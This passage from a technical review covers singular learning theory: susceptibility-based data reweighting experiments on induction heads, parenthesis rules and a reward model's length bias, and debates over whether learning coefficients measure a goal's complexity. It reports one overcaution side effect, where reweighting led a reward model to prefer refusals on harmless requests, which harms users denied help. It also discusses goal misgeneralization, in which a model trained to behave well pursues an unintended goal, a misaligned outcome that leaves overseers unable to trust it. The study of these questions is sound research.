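| With errors | Pseudo-inverse | −49.9, 50.1 | −0.50, 1.50 |
| Exact | Ridge | 1.09, −0.84 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| With errors | Ridge | −0.37, 0.62 | 0.49, 0.51 |

Ridge regularization makes the outcome almost independent of the error, but it raises both heads by about half instead of separating them. Elliott and Murfet report that for any fixed λ the estimated ridge inverse converges to the true one. They can't guarantee this for the pseudo-inverse, because it jumps when a singular value reaches zero. No method can separate two heads if the estimates are too noisy to distinguish them.

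This matters for real models because their heads respond very similarly. In the small transformer, the first principal component accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the fifth for 0.24%. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so the pseudo-inverse amplifies the fifth mode about 20 times as much as the first. Changing a single head would require even smaller modes, and the experiments below don't include this.

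### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the two-layer transformer with three million weights, where the second principal component contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. They chose this component alone as the target. For such a target, the pseudo-inverse returns the component's own pattern over the data, so they needed only each token's score on it. Induction patterns have strongly negative scores.

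They computed susceptibilities for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models on repeated passes through this text for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. In the training loss, tokens with a score below −2 had weight a, tokens with a score above 0 had weight 1, and the weight changed linearly between those two scores. With a = 4, for example, a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained four models for each of four values of a.

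| Weight a | Induction heads | Variance in second component, one model each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (unchanged) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and were stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and were stronger, often three | 2.16% |

This is much better evidence than a correlation within one trained model. The tokens that the matrix associates with the circuit drive its formation. But the intervention was not perfectly selective. Setting a = 0 also somewhat changed the average susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and the models trained this way had the highest loss on the original data.

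The experiment confirms the direction of the predicted effect but can't test its size. The formula predicts small changes in posterior averages near a finished model, while the experiment measured when induction heads formed in models trained from scratch. Wang and Murfet also chose the cutoffs and the values of a by hand. The measure of the circuit's prominence in the last column of the table doesn't rise with a, so it did not respond in proportion to the weights.

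### Simpler ways to select the same data

Wang and Murfet report no comparison with a random set of tokens or with tokens chosen by a simple rule. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made both comparisons without using susceptibilities. They trained a model with a billion weights and excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text. This rule requires only the text and excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

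To test for copying, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and asked for the last token of the repeat. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, and the model trained with the rule was right 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the effect depends on which tokens are removed. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point directed more than 80% of their attention to the token that an induction head should copy, compared with one head in the model trained with the rule.

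The rule is enough to produce the main effect, but it did not eliminate copying. At the end of training, accuracy was still about a third of the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also left out pairs of similar tokens, such as a word with and without a leading space, reduced accuracy by 89% relative to the ordinary model. Nobody has tried the rule and the susceptibility scores on the same model, so it is unclear which suppresses induction more.

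Influence functions can also select useful data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) computed how each training sample affects a measure of one head's function, using the EK-FAC approximation and only the head's own weights. They studied induction and previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. While the heads were forming, they either removed the most influential samples from the updates or duplicated them, changing at most 10% of the total. Removing these samples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random samples had no such effect.

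In these experiments, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated samples, whereas Wang and Murfet almost prevented induction heads from forming. This difference doesn't show that susceptibilities identify the relevant data better. Chen and colleagues removed whole samples, so many induction patterns remained in the rest of the text. Induction scores rose noticeably even when they excluded a random 95% of the samples from the updates. Wang and Murfet set weights for individual tokens throughout training, so they could remove far more of the pattern.

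For induction, then, susceptibilities are one of several methods that work. Wang and Murfet estimate that calculating them for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The researchers already knew what induction patterns look like, but susceptibilities could be more valuable for a pattern that nobody knows how to describe.

Wang and Murfet also used simple rules to change the training text. To suppress the spacing fin, the group of spacing tokens that stands out on the map of this model, they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces. When they mapped the retrained model on the original text, these tokens no longer formed a coherent fin. In another experiment, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a similar fin appeared for brackets. The suppression result is clearer because they mapped that model on unchanged text.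 They mapped the other model on text that contained the new runs, so some of the new structure could come from that text.

### Favoring one of two rules for parentheses

In the parenthesis task described earlier, a model's accuracy on the strings left out of the training data is near 1 if it checks the nesting and near 0 if it only compares the two counts. Here the matrix has two rows, one measured at models that check the nesting and one at models that count. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so Bayesian learning should favor the one with the lower LLC. To favor nesting, Wang and Murfet aimed to lower the average loss near the nesting solution and raise it near the counting solution. If the two rows are perpendicular and equally long, the pseudo-inverse gives each string a weight change proportional to

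(susceptibility at the counting solution) − (susceptibility at the nesting solution)

They computed this difference for 1,024 training strings, using the three clearest examples of each kind of model from a set of 30. Instead of applying the resulting weights, they inspected the strings with the largest differences, described what those strings had in common, and generated more like them.

In one version of the training data, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 "almost nested" strings, which have two surplus closing parentheses at the end. In another, they added four copies each of 19,000 "almost equal" strings and removed 67,100 other incorrect strings. In an almost equal string, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. Wang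 and Murfet then trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. With almost equal strings, more models learned to check the nesting. Both results were in the predicted direction. Since the two changes had opposite effects, a general disturbance from repeating strings or reducing their variety can't explain both.

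The explanation is less certain than the outcome, because the almost equal strings did not raise the LLC of the counting models as intended. The definitions of the strings may provide a simpler explanation. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only at the very end, so a model that tracks nesting has little evidence of the error before then. An almost equal string usually breaks the rule early and often, which makes the error easy for such a model to detect. The counts are off by only two in both cases. Someone might have chosen the same strings by thinking about the two rules, without computing anything. Wang and Murfet did not compare their data with strings designed this way, or with strings chosen by ordinary influence functions.

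The size of the effect is again untested. They replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings in one case and two thirds in the other, far more than the small change the formula assumes. They suggest that the almost nested strings had a stronger effect because they are rarer in the original data (about 500 in 100,000 random strings, compared with 3,700 almost equal ones).

### Reducing a reward model's preference for long answers

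The largest test so far is *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, partly because the preferred answers in their training data tend to be longer.

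The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by presenting correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted in Hard ones. In Normal comparisons, the styles match. The original model was right on 87.6% of the Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

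Wang and colleagues used the losses on the three kinds of comparison as observables, so the experiment tests patterning as a way to change behavior, not a claimed link between data and a particular component. They set a target of (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, and computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They also tried a target with 15 observables, which separated the three kinds of comparison by subject. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

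| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard, which measures the bias, shrank from 45 points to 17. The model lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard, so it did not get better at recognizing correct answers overall. That gain was 36 points on general chat questions, 14 on mathematics and almost nothing on code.

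The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. This shows that one can inspect the weights and correct a mistake. The target with 15 observables avoided most of the damage without this repair, but it lowered performance on RewardBench 2 more.

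The response was far from the linear prediction. With α = 250 and nβ = 300, the product αβ is about 1, so the formula predicts a drop in loss of about 1 nat on Normal and 2 nats on Hard. A model that can't tell two answers apart has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a loss can't go below zero, so such large reductions were almost certainly impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts only the direction of the change at this strength. The direction was right for Easy and Hard, but accuracy on Normal fell slightly even though the target there was a lower loss.

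The result also lacks a fully independent test. The researchers took both the observables and the main measure of success from RM-Bench, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength.

### Whether reward models need susceptibilities

As an alternative to patterning, Wang and colleagues weighted pairs by length alone in a single run, giving lower weights to pairs whose preferred answer was longer. Accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard, so the bias reversed. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for patterning in the same run.

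This length rule was very aggressive. It lowered a pair's weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation increase in the preferred answer's length advantage, while the patterning weights fell by only about 0.13 on average. Even a moderately larger advantage than usual was enough for the length rule to swap a pair's answers. Wang and colleagues note that a milder rule might work better, but they didn't test one, so the comparison shows only that patterning beats this particular rule. The patterning weights do reflect more than length, since their correlation with it was only −0.23. But among pairs of similar length, they were almost unrelated to formatting, which the benchmark also varies.

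Other approaches can improve scores on Hard without reweighting the training data. SteerRM requires no retraining and suppresses features associated with formatting while the reward model runs. Its best published gain on Hard is 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench examples to identify the features. Patterning gained 14.2 points. These figures come from different reward models, so the difference between 13.2 and 14.2 means little. Collecting more data can achieve much more. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on a far larger curated set of preference pairs, scores 86.5% on Hard and 97.0% on Easy.

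Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but the weights can be reused. Wang and colleagues applied the three-observable weights to Gemma models with two and 27 billion parameters, which gained 16.0 and 13.6 points on Hard. A Llama model with eight billion parameters gained only 2.8 points, while SteerRM gained 9.2 on a Llama reward model of the same size. The transfer within the Gemma family makes the method more practical. It also suggests that the weights depend largely on features of the training pairs that a measure requiring less compute might capture.

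Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary influence functions as a baseline, though these are the most natural choice because they are closely related to susceptibilities. One could replace the posterior covariances with EK-FAC estimates, keep the target, the pseudo-inverse and the retraining the same, and see whether the gain on Hard or the side effects change.

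## Whether these numbers measure the complexity of a behavior or concept

The parenthesis experiment relied on the claim that if two rules fit the training data equally well, learning should favor the simpler one, meaning the one with the lower LLC. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, apply the same claim to goals. A model that behaves well in training might have the intended goal or a different one that leads to the same behavior there. If researchers could measure which goal is simpler, they could say which one training is more likely to produce.

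### Comparing two solutions

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this argument using the free energy, a quantity from Watanabe's theory. The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the region's posterior probability, up to a constant that is the same for every region. After n training examples, the free energy of a small region around one solution is approximately

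free energy ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss at the solution and λ is its LLC. The region with the lower free energy is more probable.

Suppose region A contains a simple but slightly inaccurate solution, with an excess loss of 0.01 and an LLC of 10. Region B contains a more complex solution with no excess loss and an LLC of 20.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
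| 1,000 | 10 + 69 = 79 | 138 |
| 9,100 | 91 + 91 = 182 | 182 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 + 115 = 1,115 | 230 |

The posterior puts more weight on A until there are about 9,100 examples, and more on B after that. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 19,000 to 1 for A at 8,000 examples and about 2,700 to 1 for B at 10,000. If the two solutions had the same loss, the posterior would always put more weight on the one with the lower LLC, and the odds for it would grow as n¹⁰.

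The formula leaves out terms that hardly grow with n, such as how probable each region was before training. If these terms favored A by a factor of 22,000, the switch would move only to about 10,200 examples. But in a network with millions of weights, these terms could be much larger.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that even perfect training data may not be enough to produce the intended behavior. Even if that behavior is the unique minimum of the population loss, training could still favor a simpler, misaligned solution for any realistic number of examples.

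The free-energy comparison uses the same loss to measure two solutions with different weights. A data-restricted LLC instead takes one trained network and changes the loss. It can show that predicting code constrains the network's weights less than predicting all text does, but it doesn't give the probability of any alternative network. The parenthesis experiment did make the right kind of comparison, because it measured models that follow each rule on the same data. On both altered datasets, the gap between the two rules' coefficients moved in favor of the rule that more of the retrained models then learned.

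### What a subset of the data selects

One might still try to measure a behavior's complexity with a data-restricted LLC, without using it to predict whether a network will learn the behavior. One would collect the data on which the network shows behavior X, compute the LLC on those data, and call the result the complexity of X.

A subset of the data determines the inputs but not the rule the network uses on them. The string "(())" is correct whether one checks the nesting or compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a collection of such strings doesn't identify either rule. Code contains many induction patterns, but predicting code also requires spelling, indentation and memorized names, and the coefficient on code reflects all of these.

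Restricting the data to tokens that complete induction patterns would help, but the coefficient would still include weights that play no part in the behavior but could disrupt it if changed. For example, if a head adds b·x to the output and training has set b to zero, any other value of b would make the predictions worse. b therefore adds one half to the coefficient, even though ablating the head would change nothing.

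*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to choose the subset. It looks for directions in weight space that one can remove on some inputs without harm, and so finds the inputs on which each direction matters. This groups inputs by the weights the network needs for them, which is closer to grouping by mechanism than grouping by a topic such as code would be. A researcher would still have to work out which behavior, if any, each group corresponds to.

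### An upper limit on a subset's coefficient

The exact coefficient on a subset also can't exceed the coefficient on the full data, provided the trained weights are at a minimum for each part of the data. Taking the trained network as the truth, so that the loss measures how far the predictions move from its own, guarantees this. Let K and K′ be the excess losses on the full data and on the subset, measured in this way. If no input is more than c times as common in the subset as in the full data, then

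K′(w) ≤ c·K(w)

and the earlier argument about low-loss regions gives λ′ ≤ λ for the two coefficients. If the subset is one tenth of the text, for example, c is 10. The same argument works when only one component's weights vary.

The limit may not apply to the code on which Wang and colleagues found higher estimates for the induction heads, because that code came from a separate collection, CodeParrot. If some of its inputs never occur in the training distribution, no finite c exists. The higher estimates might also reflect how steeply the loss rises, which one could test using the inequality. If the loss is close to quadratic, the estimate on the subset at a given nβ can't exceed the estimate on the full data at c times that nβ, with the same pull toward the trained weights. If code makes up a tenth of the training text, one could compare the induction heads' estimates on code at nβ = 30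 with their estimates on all text at nβ = 300. If the estimates on code are still higher, steepness alone would not explain them. If they are not, steepness could account for the original result, since a simple rule such as repeating what came last time can be very important.

### Behaviors that share weights

Suppose the excess loss is a² + b² on data showing behavior X and b² + c² on data showing behavior Y. Each behavior has an LLC of 1. On a mixture of both kinds of data, the LLC is 3/2, because the weight b counts only once. Y therefore has a complexity of 1 by itself but adds only 1/2 to a network that already does X.

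The added amount is often the relevant one, since a goal that seems complicated in isolation might add little to a network that already represents most of what the goal refers to. The data-restricted LLC on Y doesn't give this amount. It is the coefficient on X and Y together minus the coefficient on X, and it depends on which other behaviors are counted as already present. By the inequality above, with the trained network as the truth, the joint coefficient is at least as large as either one alone, so the added amount is never negative.

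Susceptibilities are even harder to interpret as amounts of complexity, because they don't count constraints. For example, when the observable is the loss ½(a² + b²) and we ignore the pull toward the trained weights, the covariance formula gives the same susceptibility, −1/(nβ)², for two different shifts. The first adds a² to the loss, which constrains one weight more tightly, and the second adds ½(a² + b²), which constrains both.

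Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the observable and of the change in loss gives a correlation, which no longer depends on the size of the shift. In the example, the correlations for the two shifts are −0.71 and −1. These values show how closely each change in loss follows the observable as the weights vary, but they don't measure complexity.

### Evidence from compression

The best theoretical support for interpreting the LLC as complexity comes from Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Imagine sending n examples to someone by first describing a model and then encoding the examples with the help of that model. A more precise description of the model takes longer to send but shortens the encoded data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code of this kind whose total length exceeds that of the ideal code, which uses the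 true distribution, by

λ·log n + smaller terms

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true distribution. Under these conditions, the learning coefficient measures how much information it takes to specify a sufficiently good model.

They then tested the relationship in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship closely (R² of at least 0.98). Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but weaker pattern, and in the largest model the relationship flattened late in training.

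This is a useful check on the estimates, since rounding the weights involves no sampling. But both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves much like those for the LLC. Any quantity that rises steadily during training might fit as well. Comparing models at the same stage of training and with similar losses would be more convincing.

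The sizes don't match the theory either. An informal version of the argument implies that rounding requires about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where λ is the learning coefficient, d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted rise in loss. If ε is 0.5, λ is a few hundred and d is 6.9 billion, this is less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but distinguishing just four values takes two bits. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list estimates in the hundreds among the serious problems with current practice.

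The correlation could also arise because both measurements depend on the curvature of the loss. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and for a quadratic loss with unrelated rounding errors, the average rise in loss is proportional to the total curvature. The LLC estimates used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, settings at which they also depend largely on curvature. If this explanation is correct, the experiment shows that models become more sensitive to small changes in their weights as they learn, but not that the number of constraints grows.

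The experiment also concerns whole models and all their pretraining data. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a model may use much of its capacity to memorize text irrelevant to a particular capability, so the limit on compression should depend on the data. One could test this by compressing a model until its loss on one kind of data rises by a fixed amount, then comparing how far it was compressed with the data-restricted LLC. This would test more directly whether the coefficient measures the complexity of a behavior.

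### Goals in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, come closer to comparing goals. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and replace the loss with the regret, which is the difference between the agent's average return and the best possible one. They prove that the free-energy formula still holds under certain conditions, which deterministic environments can meet.

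In their experiment, a neural network controls a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid and receives a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward is smaller the longer the mouse takes. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. They estimated the LLC in 25 training runs, most of which passed through three policies.

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
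|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, the regret fell quickly and the LLC estimate rose. If training had stopped at the second policy, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. The intended policy had the highest LLC estimate, as assumed in the alignment argument.

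However, in every run the estimate gradually fell during the third policy, while the mouse's behavior hardly changed. The coefficient is therefore a property of particular weights rather than of the policy. One could define a policy's complexity as the lowest coefficient among all the weights that implement it, but nobody knows how to find that minimum, and training might never reach it.

The predictions that Elliott and colleagues set out to test were also qualitative. The formula predicts that the switch should happen when n/log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. Their main result confirms the order of the policies but not this timing. The formula also applies only to local minima of the regret that meet an additional condition. Training eventually left the first two policies, so they may have been nearly flat places on a downward slope rather than local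 minima.

### Simple functions and low coefficients

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason to expect the intended goal to have a high LLC. Human values involve many special rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, while a shortcut that works on most training inputs might need fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but it infers how tightly the data constrain the weights from how long a goal takes to describe, and a longer description doesn't always mean tighter constraints.

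Joar Skalse (2023) centers his objection on this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. His example is a machine that learns polynomials. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and the pattern continues up to a product of five weights for x⁴. Many polynomials pass through a single data point, and Skalse argues that a complicated one has a lower LLC than the simplest one because more of its weights can vary freely.

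The example doesn't work as intended. If the loss compares functions at enough inputs, each of the five polynomial coefficients adds exactly one half to the LLC, so every polynomial the machine can express has an LLC of 5/2. A nonzero coefficient adds one half because it fixes a product of weights at one value, which is a single constraint, and a zero coefficient gives a term such as u²v², whose exponent is also one half.

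But Skalse's general point is correct, and a different machine shows it. Let

f(x) = (a² + b² + c² + d²)·x²

The network gives the function 0 only when all four weights are zero. The excess loss near that point is proportional to r⁴, where r is the distance from zero, so the low-loss region is a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4). Its volume in four dimensions is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. The network gives the function x² whenever the weights lie at a distance of 1 from zero. The low-loss region is then a shell with thickness proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2, which makes x² simpler than 0 by this measure.

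In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to make nearly correct weights more accurate, which depends on how the model represents functions. He said it was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. Skalse agreed with the technical point but objected that the theory can't explain which functions neural networks tend to learn without also assuming that low coefficients go with simple functions. He thinks this assumption is probably true for neural networks. Murfet accepted that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks generalize well on natural data.

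In the reply, Murfet defends the free-energy comparison but not the step from a long description to a high LLC. The posterior favors a region with a low coefficient even if its function looks complicated to us. But one has to measure the coefficient in the model concerned, since neither a goal's description nor its coefficient in a different architecture determines it. Nobody has made that measurement for the intended and unintended goals of a large language model.

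*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) shows that even the function a program computes doesn't determine its geometry. Murfet and Troiani study Turing machines, idealized computers with simple programs, and allow random errors when the machine reads its program. Two programs that give the same outputs can respond differently to these errors and so have different geometries, which means Bayesian learning can prefer one of them. If a program corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms of the loss vanish, which puts an upper limit on its LLC. Error correction takes additional instructions, so a longer program may have a lower LLC than a shorter one.

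### Finite data and gradient training

Another objection is that the theory takes the number of examples to infinity while the network stays the same size. According to the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, this limit may be irrelevant to large networks because they have so many weights. A tiny change in the loss can also remove an exact redundancy between weights. Suppose the excess loss is (u + v)² + 0.000001·(u − v)². The exact LLC is 1, because both directions matter at small enough tolerances. At tolerances well above one millionth, however, the low-loss region in a neighborhood of ordinary size is a strip, and λ appears to be 1/2. This apparent value is more informative at realistic tolerances.

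The essay therefore recommends treating the estimates as physical quantities in their own right, similar to a heat capacity, instead of as approximations to the exact coefficient. This fits the results for Pythia-1B, where the estimate kept growing with nβ. It doesn't rule out comparing solutions, because the free energy doesn't require a constant λ. If λ(t) is the value that a perfect sampler would return in a region when nβ = t, with no pull toward the trained weights, then

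free energy = n·L + ∫ λ(t)/t dt + a constant

where t runs from 0 to n. The formula is exact, and if λ(t) settles at a fixed value, the integral grows as λ·log n. To compare two solutions after a million examples, one would thus need estimates at values of nβ up to a million, while typical experiments use about 30. Two solutions could easily change places between those values, since steep directions dominate the estimate at first and shallow ones count later.

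Another difficulty, noted in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al., 2024), is that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at a global minimum of the loss, which a real network doesn't reach. The paper proposes changes to the theory. One remedy is a behavioral loss, which, like the inequality for subsets, takes the trained network as the truth. The trained weights are then a global minimum by definition, but every network has a behavioral loss of zero when compared with itself, so this loss can't be used to tell which of two networks fits the training data better. A free-energy comparison still needs the training loss, and the two losses are guaranteed to give the same LLC only if the network's predictions match the true distribution.

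Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior. Skalse doesn't think this is a serious problem because the two methods, in his view, behave similarly in practice. A commenter on his post thinks the difference matters much more than many people realize, and points to networks that sometimes memorize modular addition even though a general solution exists. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors, and Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two methods an open problem.

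The experimental evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. Besides the gridworld results, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The models first approached a general solution with a low LLC estimate and later moved to a memorized one with a higher estimate. The posterior is expected to favor solutions in this order as the number of examples grows. But gradient descent can also move from simple to complex solutions for reasons unrelated to the posterior. For example, in deep linear networks it learns the strongest patterns in the data first.

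A better test would separate the amount of data from the length of training. One could train many networks for the same number of steps on different numbers of distinct examples and record which of two solutions each reaches. The free-energy formula predicts a switch at a particular number of examples, which depends on the difference between the two solutions' coefficients. If the outcome depended only on which pattern gradient descent learns fastest, there would be no reason to expect the switch at that number.
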